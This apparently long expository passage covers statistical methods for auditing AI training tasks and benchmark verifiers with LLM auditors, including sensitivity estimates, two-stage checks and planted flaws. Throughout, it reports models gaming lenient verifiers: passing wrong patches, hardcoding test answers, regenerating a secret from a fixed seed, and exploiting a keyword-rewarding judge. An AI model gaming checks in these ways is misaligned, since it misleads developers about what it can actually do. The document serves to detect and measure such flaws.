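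Independence is a strong assumption, because two copies of one language model, given similar instructions, could plausibly misread the same clean tasks. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of an intestinal infection in French sheep, adds a covariance term to each formula. Among infected animals, a positive covariance means the two tests tend to catch the same cases, which raises the overall sensitivity. Among healthy animals, it means they tend to make the same mistakes, which raises the false-alarm rate. In the example above, the overall sensitivity could be anywhere from 50% to 70%, and the false-alarm rate from zero to 2%. At 2%, 299 clean tasks would produce six false alarms instead of 0.3.

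At the opposite extreme, the two stages always disagree. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* points out that requiring both tests to be positive then gives zero sensitivity and perfect specificity. A milder version of this could occur if the first auditor specialises in subtle flaws and the second recognises only obvious ones.

### An audit with several stages

Zhang and colleagues used this approach on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark in which each task has its own scoring program. They audited 82 tasks, with about 43,000 lines of scoring code in total. A language model read each program and listed suspected flaws, called findings. A script checked that the code cited in each finding existed. A second model, the refuter, then tried to refute each finding, seeing only the finding and the code. When a surviving finding could be turned into a concrete solution, the researchers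 ran that solution through the task's scoring program.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| First model reports | 723 |
| Cited code exists | 715 |
| Survive the refuter | 158 |
| Tested by execution | 70 |
| – confirmed | 36 |
| – refuted | 2 |
| – failed to run | 1 |
| – inconclusive | 31 |

Thirty-one tests were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks in the researchers' setup, which made the comparison meaningless. Of the 38 conclusive tests, 36 confirmed the finding. This suggests that few of the findings that survived the refuter were false alarms, although findings that are easy to test may be more reliable than the rest. If the inconclusive findings were equally reliable, about 29 of the 31 would be real.

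One of the flawed programs scores a data-processing task by comparing five totals. It never checks which customer each transaction belongs to, so a solution that assigns them all to "unknown customer" earns full marks. Another looks for five text patterns in a medical-statistics script without running it, so a solution with random survival times can pass. Of the 158 surviving findings, 91 are about programs that are too lenient and 29 about programs that are too strict. The others include missing checks and crashes.

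The count of flawed tasks depends heavily on the last stage. If only findings confirmed by execution count, 27 of the 82 tasks have a flaw, compared with 62 if every finding that survived the refuter counts. The true number may be higher than 62, since a task can have flaws that the first model missed or the refuter rejected.

### Real flaws lost in checking

The refuter was told that "any doubt counts as refutation", and it rejected far more findings than it kept. Zhang and colleagues attribute 83% of the rejections to intended behaviour or exaggerated severity, and only 4% to invented numbers or misread code. They conclude that the first model tends to exaggerate rather than fabricate. But a finding with exaggerated severity may still describe a real, smaller flaw, and a check can be too weak for training even if its designer intended it. Zhang and colleagues report execution results only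 for findings that survived, so the share of real flaws that the refuter rejected is unknown.

Evidence from ordinary software suggests that such a rate can be high. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied 200 warnings that automatic tools raised about Android device drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. When filters based on GPT-5.5 made the final decision on each warning, they discarded between 11 and 18 of the 40 real bugs (27.5% to 45%).

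Li and colleagues explain that dismissing a warning is harder than confirming it, because a single run that triggers the error confirms a bug, while dismissing the warning requires showing that no run can trigger it. In one of their examples, the code checks that a number is at most 16 before using it as a limit. But the number can be a large negative value that passes the check and then becomes a positive value above 16 when the program stores it in a smaller format. An earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had both missed this bug.

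In EVIDENT, the paper's own system, the language model writes a small program that isolates the suspicious code, and a separate analysis tool, rather than the model, determines whether the error can occur in it. EVIDENT dismisses a warning only if the small program passes several checks and the tool rules the error out. With GPT-5.5, it dismissed 102 of the 160 false alarms and none of the 40 bugs. By the formula for a clean audit, zero misses in 40 cases rules out a miss rate above about 7% at 95% confidence, so the result is good but doesn't prove that EVIDENT never dismisses a real bug.

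EVIDENT classified 71% of the warnings correctly. The filters that discarded real bugs were 2 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate because they dismissed more false alarms. A developer who compared second-stage checks by accuracy alone would choose the ones that discard more real flaws, so auditors have to report Se₂ and Sp₂ separately.

If the reader catches 70% of flaws, as in the earlier example, and the second stage discards 27.5% to 45% of those, overall sensitivity falls to between 39% and 51%. At a 1% design flaw rate, the required sample rises from 427 tasks to between 589 and 777, assuming that no false alarms remain. EVIDENT would preserve more sensitivity, but at the rate it dismisses false alarms, about 1.8% of clean tasks would still be flagged, so the audit would need a cut-point or another check.

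Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results from the Chinese technology company Tencent in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*. They tested filters on 433 warnings from the company's advertising software, of which 328 were false alarms. A method that combined a language model with program analysis removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms, and they describe its recall, the share of real bugs it kept, as high. However, they relied on Tencent's reviewers to decide which bugs were real. If those reviewers missed a real bug, as reviewers did in the Android drivers, the study would count it as a false alarm and credit a filter for dismissing it.

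In Tencent's manual process, if a developer judges a warning to be false, a second reviewer checks it, and senior reviewers handle the cases that remain unresolved. Audits of training tasks could copy this safeguard, but it is slow, since developers spend 10 to 20 minutes on each warning. Rechecking a random sample of the dismissed flags would take less time and would at least show whether the second stage is losing many real flaws.

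Requiring agreement before counting an error can also make the reported error rate too low. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* reports that 12.4% of tasks in unrepaired environments were impossible to complete although the system's own checker had marked them feasible. After repair, the figure was 2.3%. A task counted as this kind of error only if a separate analysis program and the researchers both classified it as impossible, so the percentages leave out any impossible task that only one of them identified.

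### Estimating the flaw rate from the flags

When the aim is to estimate the flaw rate, false alarms and misses push the flagged share in opposite directions. If the auditor's sensitivity and specificity are known, a correction can undo both. It starts from the same equation as before:

q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp).

Multiplying out the last term gives q = p(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), and solving for p gives

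p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, trace this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. In the invented audit of 1,000 tasks at the start, the auditor had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 96%, and flagged 7.3% of the tasks. The numerator is 0.073 − 0.04, or 0.033, and the denominator is 0.66, so the formula recovers the true flaw rate of 5%.

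Edwards and colleagues report that 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. After correcting for the test's sensitivity of 94.1% and specificity of 96.9%, the estimated prevalence is 2.4%. More than half of the apparent infections were probably false alarms, even though the test was a good one.

AI researchers now use the same correction when a language model grades answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) measures the model's sensitivity and specificity on a set of answers with known labels, then applies the correction to the share of answers that the model judges correct.

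The correction has a price in sample size. Dividing by Se + Sp − 1 also divides the sampling error by that number, which is less than 1 for any imperfect auditor who does better than chance. To know p to within a margin E, the auditor must know q to within E·(Se + Sp − 1). The usual formula then becomes

n = q(1 − q) · (1.96/E)² / (Se + Sp − 1)².

If the flaw rate is 20%, sensitivity is 60% and specificity is 95%, the flagged share q is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 16%. For a margin of 5 percentage points, the required sample size is (1.96/0.05)² × q(1 − q) / (0.6 + 0.95 − 1)² = 1,536.64 × 0.1344 / 0.3025 ≈ 682.7, so the auditor needs 683 tasks. A perfect auditor would need 246.

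*Bayesian sample size determination for estimating binomial parameters* (Rahme, Joseph and Gyorkos, 1999) gives an example with a better test. In a survey of a parasite in pregnant women, a sensitivity of 95.5% and a perfect specificity raised the sample only from 384 to 422. At the other extreme, if Se + Sp equals 1, the auditor flags flawed and clean tasks equally often, and no sample is large enough. An auditor who is always wrong is as informative as a perfect one if the developer knows it, because the developer can reverse every verdict. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable as Se + Sp − 1 gets small.

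Low flaw rates are again the difficult case. To estimate a flaw rate of 1% to within half a percentage point, a perfect auditor needs 1,522 tasks. An auditor with 60% sensitivity needs 2,546 if it raises no false alarms, but 26,629 if its specificity is 95%. At that specificity, about 89% of the flags are false alarms, and random variation in their number makes it hard to tell how many tasks are really flawed.

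Checking each flag therefore helps much more when flaws are rare. With the earlier two-stage figures, adding a second reviewer cuts the sample for the 1% case from 19,389 tasks to 3,220. For a flaw rate of 20% and a margin of 5 points, it cuts the sample only from 537 tasks to 493.

The estimate can also be negative if the flagged share is below 1 − Sp, the share that false alarms alone should produce. If an auditor with 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags nine of 300 tasks, or 3%, the estimate is (0.03 − 0.05)/0.55, or −3.6%. A clean collection would give nine flags or fewer about 7% of the time, so this could be chance. It would give three or fewer less than once in a thousand audits, so if the auditor flagged only three tasks, the more likely explanation would be that its specificity is higher than the developer believed. The estimate exceeds 100% if the flagged share is greater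 than the sensitivity.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, and replaced negative estimates with zero. This is reasonable for a single collection, since a flaw rate can't be negative. But a developer who averages the results of many nearly clean collections should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zero raises the average.

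If confirmation eliminates false alarms, the correction reduces to p = q/Se. In Agents' Last Exam, execution confirmed a flaw in 27 of 82 tasks, or 33%. The true share would be about 55% if the whole procedure caught 60% of flawed tasks, and about 82% if it caught 40%. The confirmed count alone isn't enough to tell which estimate is closer.

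## How many flaws do real auditors catch, and which ones?

The sample size and the estimated flaw rate depend on the auditor's sensitivity, which few people have measured. Measuring it requires a list of flaws that someone else found in the same tasks without the auditor's help. The share of those flaws that the auditor finds, called its recall, is an estimate of its sensitivity. If the auditor helped write the list, the estimate tends to be too high, because the flaws it missed are less likely to be on the list.

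### Five models and an independent list

In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a tool called BenchGuard against such a list. BenchGuard gives a language model a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring code and software setup in a single prompt. The model checks these against each other and reports each defect it finds, with the lines of code or text that show it.

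The test used BIXBench, a benchmark of bioinformatics tasks. Experts had re-reviewed 50 of the tasks without using BenchGuard and had revised the question or answer in 17. Tu and colleagues divided these revisions into 24 separately fixable issues and counted how many each of five models reported. They called a match exact if the model found the same root cause, and partial if it only pointed to the right area.

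| Auditor | Exact matches | Exact recall | Recall with partial matches | Tasks to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 24 | 54% | 79% | 552 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 24 | 50% | 88% | 598 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 of 24 | 46% | 96% | 653 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 of 24 | 38% | 58% | 798 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 of 24 | 33% | 58% | 898 |

The last column gives the sample size from the formula, using the exact recall, 95% power and a 1% design flaw rate in a very large collection. This assumes that someone checks every flag and removes all the false alarms. These models would need roughly two to three times the 299 tasks that a perfect auditor would need.

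The definition of a match affects the result as much as the choice of model. If partial matches count, Gemini 3.0 Flash moves from third place to first, and the sample it needs falls from 653 tasks to 312. Whether they should count depends on how the report is used. A person who reads that a task's scoring looks doubtful may well find the exact problem, but an automatic repair based on the same report might fix the wrong thing.

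With only 24 issues, the margins of error are wide. The 95% interval around Claude Opus 4.6's 54% runs from about 35% to 72%, so the test can't show which of the top few models is best.

In 21 of the 24 issues, the question left out something a solver needed to know. For example, one task is to find which genes behave differently in patients and healthy controls. The reference solution adjusts for sex, but the question doesn't mention this, so a solver who makes a different reasonable choice can get a different answer and fail. The other three issues are errors in the reference answer or the method behind it. None of the 24 involves scoring code that is too lenient. The recall figures therefore mostly describe flaws that cause correct work to be rejected, and they aren't evidence that the same models would catch half of the tests that accept wrong work.

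The experts' list is incomplete too. In one task, the reference solution drops two samples, which the question doesn't mention. All five models reported this, but the experts did not. Tu and colleagues checked the reports that matched nothing on the list and found five strong candidates for issues the experts missed, though nobody has yet confirmed them as defects. If all five are real, the experts found at most 24 of 29 issues, or 83%. Adding the five to the list would also raise the best model's recall to as much as 62%, but the list would no longer be independent of the models, because they found the added issues.

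A model's recall also depends on how it does the audit. Tu and colleagues repeated the test with two coding agents, which explore a benchmark's files instead of receiving everything in one prompt. Codex matched 83% of the BIXBench issues exactly, and Claude Code matched 58%. On ScienceAgentBench, another benchmark, the two figures were reversed. With 83% recall, the sample would be only 358 tasks, but a developer who chose Codex because of its BIXBench result could get lower recall on a different collection.

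### Recall per issue and recall per task

In the sample-size formula, Se is the probability that the auditor flags a flawed *task*, while the BIXBench figures give the share of *issues* found. Of the 17 revised tasks, 12 have one issue, three have two issues, and two have three issues. An auditor who finds any one of a task's issues has flagged the task, so sensitivity per task is often higher than recall per issue.

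If each model catches each issue independently with a probability equal to its exact recall, the expected sensitivity per task is 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63% for Claude Opus 4.6. The sample size then falls from 898 to 719 tasks for Sonnet and from 552 to 476 for Opus. But the issues a model catches could be concentrated in a few tasks. The 13 exact matches by Opus could come from as few as seven of the 17 tasks (41%) or as many as 13 (76%).

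An auditor can also flag most of the flawed tasks and still miss other flaws in them. One Terminal-Bench 2.0 task asks for an adaptive rejection sampler, a program that draws random numbers from a given distribution. The maintainers changed its instructions and reference solution when they repaired 28 tasks after the audit by Buchanan and colleagues. Rajan later examined attempts from the benchmark's public leaderboard and found a sampler that had passed even though it gives wrong results for skewed distributions. The verifier tests only a standard normal distribution, and the repaired version still has this gap. An audit that flagged this task would count as a success per task, but a developer who fixed only the reported defects would still be training on a verifier that accepts wrong work.

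Sensitivity per task is the relevant measure if the developer discards flagged tasks, but a developer who repairs and keeps them also needs to know how many issues the auditor misses within each task.

### When the auditor helped to write the list

The same five models scored higher on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks. Four reached an exact recall of 58%, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 83%. The list here consisted of 12 defects that BenchGuard itself had found and the benchmark's authors had then confirmed. In one, the instructions name a file of heart recordings taken at 1,000 hertz, but the reference solution reads a 100-hertz file instead.

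The listed defects are real, but the list can't include any flaw that BenchGuard missed. Suppose the benchmark contains 40 flaws. A model that finds ten of the 12 listed ones has a recall of 83% against the list, but it may have found only 25% of all the flaws. The score mainly measures how reliably a model repeats BenchGuard's earlier findings. Tu and colleagues make the same point and don't treat the list as an independent measure of recall. Some of the difference from BIXBench may still be real, since a wrong file name is probably easier to spot than a missing statistical assumption.

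The same problem affects evidence about human reviewers, but in the opposite direction. Reviewers, including nine subject experts, had missed all 12 of these defects over several rounds. This doesn't show that their sensitivity was zero, because any defects they caught would have been fixed before release and so wouldn't be on the list. OpenAI's second audit of SWE-bench Verified has the same limitation, because it could find only flaws that the 2024 reviewers had let through.

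On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Buchanan and colleagues report that their audit workflow flagged 20 of the 28 tasks that the maintainers repaired, a recall of 71.4%. It flagged 35 tasks in total, so its precision was 57.1%. Both rates are per task, as the sample-size formula requires, but the workflow had helped to choose the repairs. It was the first to identify 14 of the 28 tasks, and the set would not include a flaw that neither the workflow nor the benchmark's users noticed. Buchanan and colleagues therefore describe the figures as agreement with the final release, not as a measure of independent discovery. They did turn off the models' web search for this test so that the models couldn't look up users' complaints.

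The precision figure depends on how common flaws are, so it can mislead when applied to a collection with a different flaw rate. Nearly a third of the benchmark's 89 tasks needed repair. The workflow also flagged 15 of the 61 tasks that the maintainers left alone, which implies a specificity of about 75%. If the same workflow audited a collection with a 1% flaw rate, only about 3% of its flags would be correct.

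Buchanan and colleagues also ran a smaller test with a better design. They applied the workflow to 34 tasks drawn at random from a draft of Harbor-Index, a collection of tasks from 29 benchmarks. The Harbor team then reviewed all 34 by hand, including those the workflow had passed. The workflow had flagged 14 tasks, and the reviewers confirmed defects in 12 of them.

The reviewers also found defects that the workflow had missed. One task had a wrong reference answer, another had scoring that varied from run to run, and a third had a question with two plausible answers. If the workflow passed these three tasks and no other flawed ones, its sensitivity was 12 out of 15 (80%) and its specificity was 17 out of 19 (89%).

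The true sensitivity could be lower than 12 out of 15. The reviewers also found two bugs in shared scoring code, which affected 13 tasks. Some of these tasks already had flags for other defects, but any that did not would count as extra misses. Reviewers who saw the flags before they read the tasks may have been inclined to agree with them. Even if 12 out of 15 is right, the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 93%.

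*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* instead measures how many defects remain after repair. Its environments are 500 generated websites, each with its own tasks, and the table gives the average number of defects per website.

| Method | Defects left | Reduction | Task-blocking defects left | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 12.4 | – | 4.9 | – |
| Fixed rules | 9.8 | 21% | 4.1 | 16% |
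| One language-model pass | 6.2 | 50% | 2.7 | 45% |
| Full system | 3.3 | 73% | 0.7 | 86% |

These reductions resemble sensitivities, but they depend on both detection and repair. A checker might find a defect that the repair then fails to fix, which would make the reduction smaller than the sensitivity. A repair can also create new defects. Any defects that the counting procedure missed are absent from every row. The percentages therefore shouldn't go into the sample-size formula as Se.

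### Auditors miss different kinds of flaw

A single sensitivity figure can be misleading because it treats all flaws as equally important. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* tests a system that has separate checkers for different kinds of defect by removing them one at a time. Without the checkers for page content, the websites had an average of 6.7 defects each, and an agent could complete 80.4% of the tasks. Without the checker that tests whether tasks are possible, the websites had fewer defects, an average of 4.9 each, but an agent could complete only 75.6% of the tasks.

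Models given the same prompt also report different kinds of flaw. On BIXBench, GPT-5.4 made seven reports that a grading model was biased towards one method of solving the task, and the other four models made none. The two Claude models reported problems with random variation in results more often than the others. These reports are unconfirmed, so the differences might partly reflect the kinds of false alarm each model tends to raise. But a developer who is particularly worried about one type of flaw would want to know a model's sensitivity to that type rather than its average over all types.

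The audit method also matters. Rajan tested the verifiers of Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark whose tasks produce scientific results such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. He took the correct outputs for 40 tasks, corrupted them in known ways, such as rescaling values, shuffling rows or deleting entries, and ran them through the verifiers. Five of the 40 verifiers accepted clearly wrong results. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks even when the locations the task asked for were missing.

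He had also used language models to attack the benchmark's tasks, and they missed all five of these flaws. In the simpler attack, a model made one or two attempts at a wrong solution that would pass. In the other, an agent had up to an hour per task to study the likely scoring and try several strategies. It finished four of the five tasks and broke none of them. So an auditor who relied on the simpler attacks would have had a measured sensitivity of 0 out of 5 for this kind of flaw.

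One of Rajan's simpler attacks exposed a flaw that spoiling correct outputs couldn't have, because the attack's output is correct. The task is to recover text stored in DNA. The verifier generates its secret text from a fixed random seed, so the attacking model regenerated the text without decoding anything.

### A stronger attacker on the same tasks

For flaws that let wrong work pass, the most direct comparison of two auditors is Rajan's repeated attack on 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 found 11 tasks hackable, meaning that they accept a wrong patch, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 found an average of 28. The ratio of these counts is 39%, but that is not necessarily the weaker model's sensitivity.

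The true figure could be much lower. Rajan doesn't report how many of the 11 tasks are also among the 28. If all of them are, the two models together found 28 flawed tasks, and the weaker one found 39% of them. If none are, the two models found 39, and the weaker one found 28% of them. Any flawed tasks that both models missed would lower the weaker model's sensitivity further. Its sensitivity is therefore at most 39%, or at most 31% when the stronger model's three runs are pooled.

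The ceiling applies only to Rajan's broader definition of a flaw, under which some of the passing patches may be acceptable alternative fixes. If the stronger model found many such cases, the ratio could understate the weaker model's ability to catch harmful flaws. But the ratios are similar under his stricter definition, which is limited to inputs from the bug report. By that definition, the weaker model found flaws in four tasks and the stronger one in nine to 12, depending on the run, for a ratio of 33% to 44%.

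Even on the most favourable reading, the effect on an audit is large. Suppose a developer plans a 299-task audit to detect a flaw rate of 1%, counting a task as flawed if the stronger model can hack it, and assumes that the weaker model finds every flaw. If the weaker model's sensitivity is actually 39%, the audit has 69% power instead of 95%, and the developer would need 762 tasks to get back to 95%.

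The number of flaws an attacker finds depends on its information as well as its ability. When Rajan stopped showing Claude Sonnet 5.5 part of the reference solution, the model found 14, 18 and 15 hackable tasks in three runs, little more than half as many as before. A developer who owns the tasks has the reference solutions and should give them to the attacker.

Anyone who publishes a sensitivity therefore needs to name the auditor and describe the list it was measured against. Rajan recommends that reports of hackability name the attacker and include repeated runs. A newer model could raise the number of hackable tasks again.

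### A model in training can search longer than the auditor

The model in training may be a stronger attacker than the auditor. Rajan's attacker had at most three tries per task in each run, but a developer may let the model attempt the same task many more times, and each success makes the behaviour that produced it more common. If a trick appears in one attempt in 1,000, the chance of it appearing at least once is 0.3% in three attempts and 63% in 1,000.

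Models don't exploit every flaw they can trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a verifier wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python". Training on this reward reduced the model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a different trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. An auditor who reads the scoring code might well report both flaws, though only the first ruined the training run.

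The list of flaws that matter in training therefore depends on the model being trained, and it may be longer than the list the developer used to measure the auditor. Suppose an auditor catches half of the flaws that an attacker of its own ability could exploit. If it inspects 598 tasks and finds no flaws, that rules out a flaw rate above 1% at 95% confidence. But suppose the trained model can also exploit an equal number of other tasks, whose flaws the auditor would always miss. The auditor then catches only 25% of the flaws the model can exploit, and the same audit rules out only rates above 2%.

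Gupta and Joshi believe that tests on a fixed set of outputs may understate how often a model in training will find exploitable errors, but they note that nobody has measured this directly in reinforcement learning. The closest result they cite is for a verifier that judges answers without a reference. It rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one.

Flaws can also remain after a benchmark is repaired. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours on a second version and repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked 100 of the remaining tasks with Claude Sonnet 5.5, once with only the information a solver has and once with the tests as well, and found wrong patches that passed on 23 of them. For one task, the patch listed the 16 queries that the tests used and the expected answer to each.

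A more thorough process can leave fewer exploitable flaws. Rajan cites a project by Zeng and colleagues in which models repeatedly attacked and repaired Terminal-Bench's verifiers. The repairs cut Claude Opus 5's attack success rate from 69.9% to 12.1%.

A model in training normally can't read the reference solution or the hidden tests, and Rajan's attacker found far fewer hackable tasks without the reference solution. A well-informed auditor may therefore find flaws that the model would never discover. The risk of overstating the protection is greatest when the auditor is weaker than the model or makes only a few attempts per task.

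### Estimating sensitivity after training

When exploits appear during training, the developer can check how well the earlier audit worked by looking up each exploited task in the audit records. If 40 of the audited tasks turn out to be exploitable and the auditor had flagged 18 of them, the auditor's estimated sensitivity is 45%.

This works only if the flagged tasks can appear among the exploited ones. Developers normally remove or repair flagged tasks before training, so every exploit occurs on a task the auditor passed, and the calculation gives zero. To avoid this, developers can keep the original versions of the flagged tasks and have the trained model attempt them, without using the rewards for further training.

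If the original versions are gone, the developer can still calculate an upper limit on the auditor's sensitivity. Suppose an audit confirmed flaws in 30 tasks, and the model later exploited flaws in another 20 that the auditor had inspected and passed. At least 50 of the inspected tasks were flawed, so the auditor's sensitivity was at most 60%. Undiscovered flaws in other inspected tasks would make it lower.

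However, exploited tasks are a biased sample of flawed tasks. Exploits don't reveal tests that reject correct work, because a correct attempt that fails looks like an ordinary failure. A flaw in a very difficult task may also stay hidden if the model never gets close to passing. Rajan's results suggest that difficulty matters. On average, the 134 public benchmark submissions he examined passed 63.5% of the tasks that Claude Sonnet 5.5 could hack and 25.7% of the others.

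Whether a training run exposes a flaw also depends on chance. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, researchers trained a model ten times against the same exploitable judge, changing only the random seed. Training collapsed in five of the runs, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers. A developer who trained only once could easily have concluded that the judge was sound.

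An auditor also has to notice the exploits. Rajan checked 384 rewarded attempts from Open-SWE-Traces, a public training set from NVIDIA, and classified nine of them (2.3%) as wrong fixes. Eight others were in doubt because only one of his two screening models had flagged them as wrong. Counting all eight as wrong would raise the figure to 4.4%. The whole check cost only $2.51, but it too can miss wrong fixes.

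These misses are a bigger problem if the same model does the audit and the later check. A flaw that it can't recognise would be missing from both lists, and the estimated sensitivity would be too high. Flaws that a model happens to find in training may also be easier than average for an auditor to find, which would also make the estimate too high. The developer should leave out any flaw that drift caused after the audit, since the auditor didn't miss it.

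A retrospective estimate becomes available only after the model has trained on the flawed tasks, so it is most useful for planning the next audit. To estimate an auditor's sensitivity before training, a developer needs a list of known flaws, and one way to get that list is to plant flaws in the tasks.

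## How can planted flaws measure an auditor's detection rate?

In a planting study, a developer damages some sound tasks on purpose, mixes them with undamaged ones and counts how many of the damaged tasks the auditor flags. The developer knows what is wrong with each damaged task, so the list of planted flaws is complete even if the auditor misses some. The main doubt about the method is whether planted flaws are as easy to find as natural ones.

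### Radar screens, software and baggage

In *The Psychology of Computer Programming*, from the early 1970s, Gerald Weinberg proposed adding random errors to a program and recording where they were, without telling the programmer who had to test it. He took the idea from SAGE, an American air-defence system whose operators watched radar screens for eight hours at a stretch for events that hardly ever happened. The system showed them artificial aircraft, which kept them alert and measured how well each operator was doing. Weinberg mainly wanted to train and motivate programmers, and he admitted that real bugs were harder to imitate than real aircraft.

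Harlan Mills of IBM used planted errors in 1972 to estimate how many natural errors a program contains. Suppose someone plants S errors, and testers then find s of them along with n natural ones. If the testers find both kinds at the same rate, they have found a share s/S of the natural errors too, so the estimated total is

N = n · S / s.

Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* gives an example in which testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 natural ones. The estimated number of natural faults is 219 × 100/73, or 300, so about 81 are still in the program.

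The estimate depends on planted and natural errors being equally easy to find. GeeksforGeeks' *Mills’ Error Seeding Model* (2024) explains that, under this assumption, the number of planted errors among those found follows the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes sampling from a small collection of tasks.

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested the assumption on 17 Pascal programs written by different people to do the same job. The researchers made 408 versions with one planted error each and measured how long each version ran before it failed. Both planted and natural errors could be extremely hard to find, which supports Mills's comparison. But errors of the same type varied in difficulty, and a planted error occasionally corrected a natural one. Similarly, a flaw planted in a training task could fix an existing one, for example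 by loosening a tolerance that had been too strict.

Airports test baggage screeners with a method called threat image projection. The X-ray machine's software adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the image of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. The share of these pictures that a screener reports estimates the screener's sensitivity. The share of planted flaws that an auditor finds in training tasks estimates the auditor's sensitivity in the same way.

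### Planting flaws in training tasks

The developer first chooses the types of flaw to plant. To make a verifier accept wrong work, they can delete one of its checks, widen a numerical tolerance, or compare only a total instead of every row. To make it reject correct work, they can require a function name that the task description never mentions, or delete a necessary sentence from that description. Missing information accounted for 21 of the 24 issues that experts found in BIXBench, so a developer who only deletes checks would learn little about how well an auditor finds missing information.

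Each planted flaw should go into a task that was sound beforehand, and many tasks are not. Zhang and colleagues tested the verifiers of 146 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, using solutions known to be right or wrong. Some of the wrong solutions were near-misses, which left out one step of the reference solution or changed one value slightly. The verifier accepted at least one near-miss on 33 tasks, and a solution that did nothing passed the database check on another 24. Only the other 89 would have been suitable for planting.

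The developer then confirms each planted flaw by running code. If the flaw makes the verifier accept wrong work, the developer needs a wrong solution that the original verifier rejects and the altered one accepts. Such a solution is usually easy to find when the flaw is a deleted test. Zhang and colleagues deleted a test from each of 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and for every task at least one of their prepared solutions exposed the deletion.

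To plant a flaw that rejects correct work, the developer needs a correct solution that differs from the reference and that the original verifier accepts but the altered one rejects. The reference should still pass, or anyone who runs it will notice the planted flaw. A language model asked to write over-strict tests may well write ones that the reference fails. When Rajan had a model write tests to block wrong patches, 61.9% of the tests failed on the reference solution.

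A deliberately damaged solution isn't always wrong. Zhang and colleagues made 133 damaged versions of correct results for Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example by cutting the reference script short or changing a value in an output file. The official tests accepted 44 of them, and 34 of those still met every requirement of the task. A model asked for wrong solutions can also produce correct ones. When Rajan's attacker could not see the reference solution, 28 of its 91 passing patches were the correct fix. Someone therefore has to check that a solution is wrong before using it to confirm a planted flaw.

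The developer should also run each solution several times. Zhang and colleagues ran theirs three times and dropped two of the 140 SWE-bench tasks because the verdict changed between runs. These checks don't have to be expensive. Rajan's execution checks on SWE-bench cost $14.36 in model fees and took a few hours of computing.

Next, the developer mixes the planted tasks with unaltered ones, puts them all in the same format and keeps the answer key away from the auditor. Before the audit, the developer should decide what counts as finding a plant. A strict rule requires the auditor to name the right cause in the right place, as Tu and colleagues did for their exact matches. If any flag on a planted task counts, false alarms raise the score. An auditor who recognises 60% of the plants and raises false alarms on a quarter of the other tasks would flag 70% of the planted tasks.

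A language model can compare the auditor's reports with the key, but a person should check a sample of its decisions. In a related task, Rajan's model judge decided whether a new test would block a particular wrong patch. Execution could check 61 of the judge's yes answers, and 30 of those were wrong.

After the study, the developer restores the original tasks from saved copies. Simon Fraser University repeats a software engineering guide's warning about the risk of leaving planted faults in a program. In a training set, a forgotten plant would reward wrong work. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites an experiment in which making half of the training verifiers too lenient lowered the model's true capability by 7 points. But Rajan cites another experiment, on short Python problems, in which leaky tests made a difference of only 0.2 points.

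### How many plants are enough

If the auditor finds k of m plants, the estimated sensitivity is k/m. An auditor who finds 16 of 20 has an estimated sensitivity of 80%, but the exact binomial interval at 95% confidence runs from about 56% to 94%. At a true sensitivity of 56%, an auditor would find 16 or more of the plants only 2.5% of the time, and at 94% would find 16 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The interval narrows slowly as the number of plants grows:

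| Plants | Found | 95% interval for Se |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 44% to 97% |
| 20 | 16 | 56% to 94% |
| 50 | 40 | 66% to 90% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |

Often the developer only wants to show that the sensitivity is above some minimum, so a one-sided 95% confidence bound is enough. An auditor with sensitivity Se finds all m planted flaws with probability Seᵐ. At a sensitivity of 90%, that probability is 5.2% for 28 planted flaws and 4.7% for 29. Showing a sensitivity above 90% with 95% confidence takes at least 29 planted flaws, and with exactly 29 the auditor must find them all. If the auditor finds every planted flaw, the minimum number is 14 for 80%, 59 for 95%, and 299 for 99%. These are the same sample sizes as for a perfect auditor, with the share of missed flaws in place of the flaw rate.

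A test that allows no misses will fail many good auditors. An auditor with a true sensitivity of 95% would find all 29 plants only 23% of the time. A developer who plants more flaws can allow a miss or two, since finding 45 out of 46 or 59 out of 61 also shows a sensitivity above 90%.

The interval treats each planted flaw as an independent trial. If a developer deletes the same line from 20 tasks that share a template, an auditor who spots one deletion will probably spot them all, so the 20 flaws provide little more information than one.

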